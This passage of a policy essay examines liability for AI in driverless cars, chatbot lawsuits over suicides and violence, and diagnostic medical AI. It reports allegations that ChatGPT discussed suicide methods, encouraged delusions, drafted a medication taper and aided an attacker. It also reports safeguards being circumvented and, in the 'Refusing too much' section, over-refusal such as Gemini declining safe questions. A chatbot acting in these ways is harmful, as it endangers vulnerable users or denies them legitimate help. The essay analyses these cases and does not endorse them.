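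These promises did not lead to wide use. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain freeways in two states, at up to 40 mph and in good conditions. Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class in January 2026, reportedly because of low demand and high costs. In China, BYD promised in 2025 to cover losses from automated parking, which happens at very low speed. Carmakers seem to accept responsibility where they expect few serious crashes, so these promises may reflect how limited the products are and may not lead to broader ones.

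Tesla has put driver assistance into millions of cars without making such a promise. This fits Shavell's prediction that companies will expand an activity when they do not bear the full cost of its accidents. In April 2026 Musk delayed unsupervised driving in customers' own cars until at least the end of the year, according to The Next Web. Liability may be one reason for the delay, but technical limits could explain it too.

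Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government, not the carmaker, decides whether a car qualifies as self-driving. To be authorized, the car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Each authorized car must have a company that answers to the regulator for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light. The Act also makes it a crime to market driver assistance in a way that leads people to think the car can legally drive itself, which is much the same issue as in California's dispute with Tesla.

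Compensation mostly follows an earlier law, from 2018. The insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove a software defect first.

It is too early to say whether the Act will increase deployment. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring in the full system in the second half of 2027. Waymo announced plans for London in 2025, but it had already expanded in American cities without such a law.

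### Whether liability delays safer cars

The Chamber of Commerce argues that the Benavides verdict punishes Tesla for innovating. An ordinary car from 2019 would not have braked for McGee either, but a jury would probably not have blamed its maker. If adding one safety feature exposes a company to claims that it should have added others, some companies will add none. The proposed features can also create risks. Automatic braking for objects outside the lane, for example, could make a car stop for hazards that are not there and cause a rear-end collision.

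This argument holds only if Autopilot made driving safer overall, or at least did not make McGee more willing to look away. The evidence of a safety benefit is much stronger for Waymo than for Autopilot, so delaying driverless taxis would probably lead to more deaths than restricting Autopilot to suitable roads.

A carmaker could still have too little reason to sell a safer self-driving car. Suppose human drivers would cause $100 million in claims over a certain distance, and the software would cause $10 million over the same distance. Society gains $90 million, but the carmaker now owes $10 million that its customers and their insurers would otherwise have paid.

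But customers would no longer need to insure against the original $100 million, so they should be willing to pay well over $10 million more for cars whose maker covers the crashes. A taxi company benefits even more directly, because it has to insure its fleet whether a person or software drives. Motor insurers also have years of claims to work from, unlike the insurers now excluding AI from general business policies.

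If there are 92 percent fewer injury claims than with human drivers, the saving would disappear only if the average claim were 12.5 times as large. Claims are likely to be larger, because most drivers cannot pay the full damages when they cause a very serious injury. Many states require them to carry only about $25,000 of cover for injuring one person, and few could pay even a small part of the $129 million loss in the Benavides case. A victim of a robotaxi can pursue a company with billions of dollars. Some of the increase would therefore compensate victims for losses they previously bore themselves, which is a reason to make the company pay, even if that slows deployment a little.

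Waymo's results in Austin suggest that past claims are a less reliable guide in a new city, so insurers may also charge more there. But so far liability does not seem to have slowed Waymo's expansion much. It passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026 and drove about 70 million more by the end of June.

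## Chatbots and harm to users: lawsuits and changes to the product

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI has since barred minors from open-ended chat and filed for bankruptcy. OpenAI, which now faces lawsuits from nine states and many families, has added parental controls to ChatGPT and begun estimating its users' ages. The lawsuits probably hastened these product changes, but regulators, journalists and legislators were pressing the same companies in the same weeks. There is little evidence that the changes have made users safer.

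### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Users of Character.AI talk to AI characters, most of which other users created. The technology came from Google, which, according to Garcia's suit, decided in 2021 not to launch an early version after employees warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that this is only an allegation and that either company may have dealt with the concern later. Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that investors valued it at over $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought both founders back.

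If the allegation is right, Google held back a product that a much poorer company released. Google may have been protecting its reputation more than avoiding lawsuits, but the legal risk still fell on a company less able to pay damages.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had become deeply attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She alleged design defects including the lack of age checks and of a filter for obscene material, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

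In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component, because Google had allegedly helped integrate its models into the app.

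Goldman fears that this second point could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for what its customers build. Suppliers might then stop letting other companies adapt their models, much as DuPont stopped selling polymer to implant makers. But Conway's order relied on Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). A supplier that sells the same model to everyone could argue it was much less involved.

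No appeals court reviewed the ruling. Free speech and digital rights groups supported an immediate appeal, but in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google settled with Garcia and with the families in four other cases. The terms are confidential.

### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but did not end the conversations. They argue that the product was defective because OpenAI designed the model to be agreeable and keep users talking, and that OpenAI rushed safety tests before releasing it. Their claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn,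 negligence and wrongful death.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. Later plaintiffs include a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. They argue that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

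Other cases concern violence. After a Connecticut man killed his mother and then himself, her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoia about her. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). When a woman sued over the same shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

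Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, after an investigation that he had widened to consider criminal charges. In September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adopted more safety measures, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). If OpenAI faced only damages, it could decide whether a new model was worth the legal cost. An injunction would force OpenAI to hold back new models for every use, including those unrelated to violence.

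Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some complaints also cover computer crimes by AI agents. The states have an advantage over the families who sued, because a state can try to show that OpenAI misled consumers without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

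No chatbot injury case, including Raine, appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, so companies have been responding to the prospect of liability and the cost of defending themselves.

### What the companies changed

Most of the changes are safer design, but the strongest restrictions on minors are withdrawal:

| Date | Change | Type of response | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
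| October 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and a notice after an hour of use | Safer design | Garcia files suit |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Safer design | Two Texas families sue; Texas opens an investigation |
| August 2025 | OpenAI announces break reminders and work on detecting distress | Safer design | Press reports of delusions; Raine not yet filed |
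| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, with alerts about acute distress | Safer design | Raine; federal inquiry; Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Withdrawal | Federal inquiry; new California law; bill in Congress |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts using age prediction to restrict content for likely minors | Safer design, with some withdrawal | California law takes effect |
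| January 2026 | Meta says it will suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters | Withdrawal | Federal inquiry; child safety trial approaching |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, the model in many of the suits, from ChatGPT | Withdrawal | Suits pending; OpenAI cites low use |

Character.AI had less reason than OpenAI to keep teenage users. Fewer than 10 percent of its users said they were under 18, and the company was losing money. It could remove a large legal risk by giving up a small part of its business, as Craigslist did with its personal ads. Teenagers use ChatGPT for homework and may become paying customers as adults, so OpenAI kept them and restricted what the chatbot would discuss.

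Age prediction inconveniences some adults. OpenAI's software estimates a user's age from their behaviour and account details, and gives the restricted version to anyone it flags as possibly under 18. An adult flagged by mistake has to prove their age, for example with a selfie.

### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

The evidence that the lawsuits led to these changes is mostly their timing. Character.AI announced its first measures as Garcia sued, and its model for teenagers three days after the Texas families sued. OpenAI published a safety plan on the day the Raines sued, and admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. But a company cannot build a new model in three days, so some of this work must have begun earlier, perhaps because the companies expected lawsuits, or perhaps for other reasons.

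By September 2025 so many events overlapped that their timing does little to show what caused the changes to the products. On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information about child safety from seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta. On September 16 Adam Raine's father and Garcia (2025) testified in the Senate, and OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction the same day. Character.AI announced its ban on October 29, a day after two senators introduced a bill to prohibit AI companions for minors. The company attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators.

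California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, cannot fully explain Character.AI's ban because the law requires much less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide that refers users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps against sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it could lead to a total ban on minors using such products. Character.AI chose such a ban for its open-ended chat two weeks later.

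SB 243's rules for minors apply only when a company knows the user's age, so the law by itself gives companies a reason not to find out. Lawsuits may help to fill this gap. Garcia's claim encourages companies to check ages because it treated the lack of age checks as a design defect.

Meta, the closest thing to a comparison group, made similar changes even though no prominent suit blamed its chatbots for a teenager's suicide. In August 2025, two weeks after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed romantic conversations with children, Meta retrained its chatbots to avoid discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers. Press coverage and political pressure can therefore produce such changes without a suit over a chatbot-related death. The comparison is imperfect because Meta faced many suits over social media and teenagers.

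The lawsuits also added to the other pressures on companies. Many of the news reports were about the suits, and Garcia campaigned for SB 243. Even if a company changed its product only because of journalists or the FTC, evidence that a family's lawyers made public may have contributed to that pressure. The suits therefore probably had a larger effect than expected damages alone, but there is not enough published evidence to estimate either effect.

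### Arbitration clauses and bankruptcy

Companies have also tried to leave more of the risk with users. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which require parental permission for minors and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also cited a term under which people use the service at their own risk. A Texas mother told the Senate in 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into private arbitration, arguing that her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said the company had also argued that those terms limited its liability to $100, which Character.AI denied.

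Such terms give companies little protection in the worst cases. Minors can often cancel contracts, and the victims of a shooting never agreed to any terms. Arbitration may still reduce the number of claims from adults. It also weakens one of the main ways the suits seem to have influenced product design, because it keeps evidence out of public view.

Character.AI's bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 may shift much more of the cost. The company cited potential legal liabilities as one cause, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Liability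 may have hastened the failure, but it was not the main cause.

The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, people with unpaid claims over past harm will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside the company's other creditors. The winning bidder for the platform offered $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. The $44.7 million in cash is less than the company's debts, which exceed $50 million according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and bankruptcy costs will reduce the cash available to creditors.

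The chatbots would continue under a new owner. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the buyer is a company formed in November 2026 and owned by a venture fund. The buyer would be responsible for its own conduct, but victims may again face a company with few assets. In October, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. The buyer has since agreed not to take over the accounts of users under 18. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

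When a manufacturer is insolvent, victims have a reason to sue its suppliers, as with Vitek's jaw implants. Google was the obvious supplier to sue in Garcia. Character.AI has since moved from training its own models to adapting open-weight ones, so the next defendant could be a developer that only published a model. Such a developer would be much less involved than Google allegedly was, and Conway's reasoning might not apply to it.

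### Whether the changes work

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a new version of GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, as judged by clinicians, though OpenAI chose both the conversations and the clinicians. Earlier that month, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a less favourable test. It sent each model 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders, and judged 53 percent of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43 percent of GPT-4o's. The two results may not conflict, because the group seems to have tested GPT-5 before OpenAI's update.

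Parental controls depend on teenagers staying logged in to an account that a parent has linked. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, got around them within minutes by logging out and creating a new account. As the parent, he waited about a day for an alert about a conversation on suicide. Controls like these may help families who already discuss such things, but do less for a teenager who is hiding a crisis.

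No published study seems to have measured where Character.AI's young users went after the ban. Some probably claimed to be adults, and others may have moved to smaller role-play apps or open-weight models with fewer safeguards. Research on pornography suggests that such shifts can be large. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) found that after American states required age checks, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for a major site that did not comply rose by 48 percent. Those searches include adults avoiding identity checks, so they do not show what teenagers would do. Chatbot users may also be less likely to switch, since a new app would not have a character's memory of their past conversations.

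### Causation, free speech and users who seek help

OpenAI's main defence in Raine is that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It says that Adam had considered suicide for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards. His parents reply that OpenAI could easily have foreseen him getting around them, and that it had detailed warnings in its own records. Those records distinguish a chatbot from most products, because a seller does not usually learn what a buyer intends, whereas OpenAI's software processes every message. The same point can be made against OpenAI's argument about the Florida shooting, though its strength there depends on what the gunman wrote and whether a reasonable reviewer would have recognized a threat among billions of ordinary messages.

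Nobody can work out from the lawsuits whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate. In October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. At the world's average suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some deaths will therefore follow long conversations with ChatGPT by coincidence. The chatbot may also have prevented other deaths, which would not lead to lawsuits. In an individual case, a court can still examine the person's messages for evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

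The free speech argument is that a chatbot's words are expression, and that courts have often dismissed claims blaming films, games or music for a suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes a second version, in which damages would violate users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. Goldman thinks this was plainly wrong. He also thinks there is no real line between an app's design and its content, because one cannot discuss the defects without discussing what the chatbot says.

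Garcia replied that requiring age checks or a filter would not change any protected speech. Her argument works well for age checks, time limits and alerts to parents, which a company can add without changing what the chatbot tells adults. It is weaker for the claim that a model is too agreeable, because fixing that means changing what the model says. Courts that accept Conway's distinction may therefore encourage companies to invest more in age checks and similar controls than in better answers.

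Finally, JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that strict liability could discourage AI systems whose large benefits are hard to see in a single case. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have nobody else to talk to. The chance that chatbots help these users is a good reason not to make companies pay for every suicide that follows a conversation, but it is a weaker objection to negligence claims, which succeed only if the company failed to take reasonable care.

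### Refusing too much

A chatbot company can avoid some lawsuits by refusing to discuss a subject at all. Let v be the benefit of an answer to users, r the part of that benefit the company earns, h the expected harm from the answer, and s the share of the harm that the company expects to pay. Society gains from the answer if v is greater than h, but the company gains only if

r > sh

Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is safe. A good answer is worth $2 to the average user, and the company earns 2 cents from it. One answer in 10 million contributes to a death, valued at $10 million, so the expected harm is $1 per answer. Society therefore gains an average of $1 each time the chatbot answers. But if the company expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, its expected legal cost is 10 cents per answer, five times what it earns, so it has the chatbot refuse. With immunity,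 the company would let the chatbot answer even if the expected harm were $10.

A company also risks losing users to competitors if its chatbot refuses too often. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in October 2025 that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect people with mental health problems, and that this had made it less useful to many others. He said OpenAI would relax the restrictions for most adults. Commercial pressure can therefore limit excessive caution, but it can also weaken useful safeguards.

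Researchers at RAND, a research institute, tested how three chatbots handled 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had rated by risk. None directly answered the most dangerous questions. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones, but Google's Gemini often refused even these, including requests for basic statistics. Liability may not explain Gemini's refusals, since a company might be just as cautious to protect its reputation. The results for ChatGPT and Claude show that a model can refuse the most dangerous questions without refusing the safest ones.

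Refusing to help can also harm users. Someone in distress who gets only a hotline number may stop talking, or ask a less careful chatbot. Their family would find it harder to sue over a refusal, because the transcript would contain no harmful advice. Courts could reduce this imbalance by judging whether a company's whole response was reasonable, including how it treats people it turns away. SB 243 gives companies some guidance by requiring a crisis protocol, but following it does not protect them from other claims. They therefore still have a reason to refuse more than the law requires.

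## Doctors using diagnostic AI: liability on the professional who adopts it

Unlike most chatbot users, patients usually have a doctor checking the AI's output, and if something goes wrong they generally sue the doctor or the hospital. Most developers of medical AI disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of its output, and a bill in the US Senate would give them immunity if they published certain details of their systems. Fear of lawsuits has not stopped doctors from adopting AI, but experiments with mock jurors suggest that it gives them a reason to agree with the software, which weakens their review as a safeguard.

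### Exposed in both directions

A doctor is liable for malpractice when a patient is injured by care below the standard of a competent doctor in the same speciality. Suppose an AI system recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the doctor follows the advice and the dose harms the patient, the doctor may be liable for departing from normal practice. A doctor who prescribes the normal dose is usually not liable, even if the higher dose would have worked better. A doctor thinking only about lawsuits would therefore use AI to confirm standard treatment and otherwise ignore its advice.

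Doctors have less of this protection when they diagnose, because there is no standard answer to whether a particular scan shows bleeding. If the AI flagged a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, the patient's lawyer can argue that the bleed was visible and that the radiologist had a warning.

The standard of care also changes as doctors adopt new tools. Courts learn what competent doctors do mainly from expert witnesses, so once most specialists rely on a tool, ignoring it may look careless. The change will probably be slow, since courts often accept older methods that a respectable minority of doctors still use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 17 percent of doctors said they used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12 percent in 2024. In 2018, Japan's health ministry defined AI as a tool and left final responsibility for the diagnosis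 with the doctor, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether ordinary people share the law's preference for standard care. In March 2020, American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. About a third failed comprehension checks and were excluded, which left 1,356 people in the analysis.

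Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts leave the decision to juries. These are the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision:

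| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The ratings depended on the AI's advice as well as on whether the care was standard. In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. By 2023, these effects among Americans had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. Rejecting unusual advice did not protect a doctor, since the 2023 ratings for accepting and rejecting the high dose were statistically equivalent. Both teams conclude that malpractice law may be less of a barrier to medical AI than legal scholars feared.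 But both stories involved a hospital that already used the AI routinely, so they cannot show whether a hospital would be safer from liability without it.

Radiologists seem more likely to be held liable for a missed diagnosis when they disagreed with the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. In the brain bleed case, 56 percent sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

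Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. Some participants learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "all clear" results that are wrong. When the AI had also missed the bleed, this information cut the share of participants who sided with the patient from half to a third. Learning the AI's error rates also made participants more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it.

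*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study in Nature Health, tested whether radiologists could reduce their liability by also reading a scan before seeing the AI's result. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75 percent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand, 74 of 140 (53 percent) did. A first reading without AI may therefore remove most of the penalty, but it takes up time that the software might have saved.

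These percentages reflect individual opinions. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. The participants also knew that the patient had been harmed. A doctor deciding whether to trust an AI does not yet know the outcome, and must also consider how likely each choice is to cause harm.

### Unnecessary tests

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have too much reason to agree with AI. A lawyer can use their decision against them if they dismiss a correct warning, but if they accept a false one, the patient has another scan, which the patient or an insurer usually pays for.

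The value of the extra scans depends on how often the warnings are right. Suppose a radiologist doubts a warning, and a follow-up scan costs $500. If one in 20 such warnings is correct, the hospital finds a bleed for every $10,000 it spends, which is worthwhile. If only one in 5,000 is correct, each bleed costs $2.5 million to find. The radiologist may order the scan in both cases, because they could be sued over a missed bleed and don't pay for the scan.

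### Whether liability changes what doctors do

Doctors worry about liability. In the AMA survey, they ranked clear liability rules highest among seven regulatory changes that would make them more likely to adopt AI. Yet the share using AI for at least one task at work rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in early 2026. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39 percent, followed by paperwork such as discharge instructions and visit notes. Doctors may be starting with uses where mistakes are easier to catch, but diagnostic tools are also relevant to fewer doctors.

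In interviews, health care professionals worry about both relying too much on AI and not following its recommendations. All ten doctors in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) were concerned about relying on AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. One also worried about having to document whether they had accepted the AI's recommendation. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 professionals feared the legal consequences of not following a recommendation. Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) that a doctor who consults AI and then disagrees with it takes on a legal risk. He thinks fear of this risk keeps doctors from consulting AI in highly uncertain cases, where it could help most.

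The best recent experiment, Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), concerns responsibility in general, not lawsuits. Ninety-six doctors on a Chinese research platform diagnosed ten written cases, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and could revise their own. Liu and Wu told one group that they were fully responsible for the result and another that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. They reminded a third group of its responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed, and gave a control group no such instructions.

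Doctors with full responsibility were right in 59.6 percent of cases, almost the same as the control group's 59.2 percent. Doctors who shared responsibility scored 49.6 percent, though this difference from the control group could be due to chance. The group with reminders scored 71.7 percent. It revised its diagnoses about as often as the group that shared responsibility, so its advantage over that group came from making better revisions. Each group had only 24 doctors and nobody faced a real claim, but the result suggests that a timely reminder may do more to encourage careful review than the threat of liability. Nobody seems to have measured how often doctors override AI in real hospitals before and after a change in liability.

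### Contracts between hospitals and developers

A hospital can ask an AI developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses if a patient sues, but developers usually offer little. The *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* from Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises hospitals, warns that most developers refuse to guarantee accurate output. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* lists other common limits. The indemnity may exclude whatever the AI produces in response to a user's prompt, especially if the hospital has modified the model, and may cover only uses the developer has authorized.

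These terms do not bind patients, who can still sue the developer. But American courts have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability to medical software when a doctor makes the final decision, so the doctor remains easier to sue.

In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, argues that hospitals could get better terms from AI developers because many developers are competing for customers and want access to patient data. She also says that a poor model nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers will struggle to prove that the poor model caused the injury.

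The division of liability can determine whether a hospital adopts a tool that would help its patients. Suppose 90 patients a year are injured without AI, and the hospital pays for half of the injuries, or 45. With AI, the hospital would pay for 80 percent. If the AI cuts the total to 50, the hospital pays for 40 and gains by adopting it. If the AI cuts the total only to 70, the hospital pays for 56 and has a financial reason to refuse, although 20 fewer patients would be injured.

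### Developers that accept liability

Digital Diagnostics sells a system, originally called IDx-DR, that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, without a specialist reading the images. The company carries malpractice insurance for the system and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. *A Delphi consensus statement for digital surgery* notes that the AMA wants the creators of all autonomous medical AI to do the same.

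A promise to accept liability costs less for a company with a better product. If one test in 10,000 leads to a $200,000 claim, accepting liability costs $20 per test. A competitor whose product causes ten times as many injuries would have to add $200 to its price. A company's willingness to accept liability therefore gives customers who cannot judge the software themselves some evidence of its quality.

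Digital Diagnostics promised to accept liability for a narrow task, as carmakers did for automated parking. The company knows what kind of image its system will receive and which disease the system will look for, so the error rate is much more predictable than that of a general-purpose model that answers any medical question. A developer can avoid liability by selling its system as an assistant, even if doctors rarely disagree with it, much as Tesla leaves legal responsibility with a supervising driver.

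### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025) in June 2025. The bill would create a safe harbour for developers whose AI makes an error while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. The developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, which VentureBeat (2025) describes as the system's full standing instructions. The developer would also have to tell professionals about known weaknesses, and update all these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw. It could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justified each omission in writing.

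The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. Professionals would remain liable for their own negligence.

Lummis argues that unclear liability slows the adoption of useful AI, and that professionals cannot use a tool responsibly without knowing its limits. The juror experiments partly support the second point, since published error rates could help a doctor explain overruling the AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised on the bill, tentatively endorsed the bill but objected that a company could opt out by accepting liability and keeping its specification secret. He also thought that 30 days could be too long in a crisis and that companies might withhold too much.

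A developer would opt out if secrecy were worth more to it than immunity. Doctors and hospitals already bear most of the liability for medical AI, so immunity may not be worth much to developers, and opting out could be attractive. Patients would at least keep their right to sue a company that opted out.

A more serious weakness of the bill is that, even when developers comply, immunity without a strict regulator weakens their incentive to improve a product, as in the vaccine example. A developer could disclose a known flaw and leave it unfixed, even if fixing it would cost less than the injuries it caused, unless customers objected or a court considered this reckless. If a careful doctor then relied on the system and missed a tumour, the doctor would not be negligent and the developer would be immune. The patient might have a claim against the hospital for choosing the system badly, or no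 claim at all. Unlike the vaccine law, the RISE Act would not create a compensation fund.

Doctors also want protection from liability (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). If Congress shielded both doctors and AI developers, even more patients would have nobody to sue. The RISE Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee and appears to have advanced no further. It would have taken effect on December 1, 2025, and it will expire in early January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

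### How pressure on doctors reaches developers

Liability on doctors can still improve the software if it leads them to stop using flawed products. Suppose a developer earns $10 each time a doctor uses its tool, and doctors would use it 1,000 times if they faced no liability. Fixing a flaw would cost $3,000. If moderate liability leads doctors to use the tool 100 fewer times, the developer loses $1,000, which is less than the fix would cost, so it leaves the flaw in place. If heavier liability leads to 500 fewer uses, the developer loses $5,000, so it pays for the fix and doctors go back to using the tool.

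*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a 2024 federal rule against discrimination by medical algorithms. In the model, a doctor may be liable for following wrong advice about a patient from a disadvantaged group if the AI is less accurate for that group. As liability rises, doctors first use the AI less for those patients, then more as the developer improves it. The model leaves out malpractice, but similar reasoning applies there. That reasoning would also fit the earlier finding that inventors filed fewer medical device patents in states that capped malpractice damages.

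The mechanism depends on doctors knowing which products are safer. Luan and colleagues assume that doctors know how accurate the AI is, but in practice this is often difficult to find out. The FDA had authorized 1,614 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, many with little or no published clinical evaluation. Disclosure rules like those in the RISE Act would therefore make liability on doctors more effective, whether or not developers have immunity.

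Developers may also design their systems to protect themselves from lawsuits. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, analyses how they could do this through a system's advice and its records. For example, a system that flags every faint shadow would miss very little, but doctors would have to dismiss hundreds of false alarms at their own risk.

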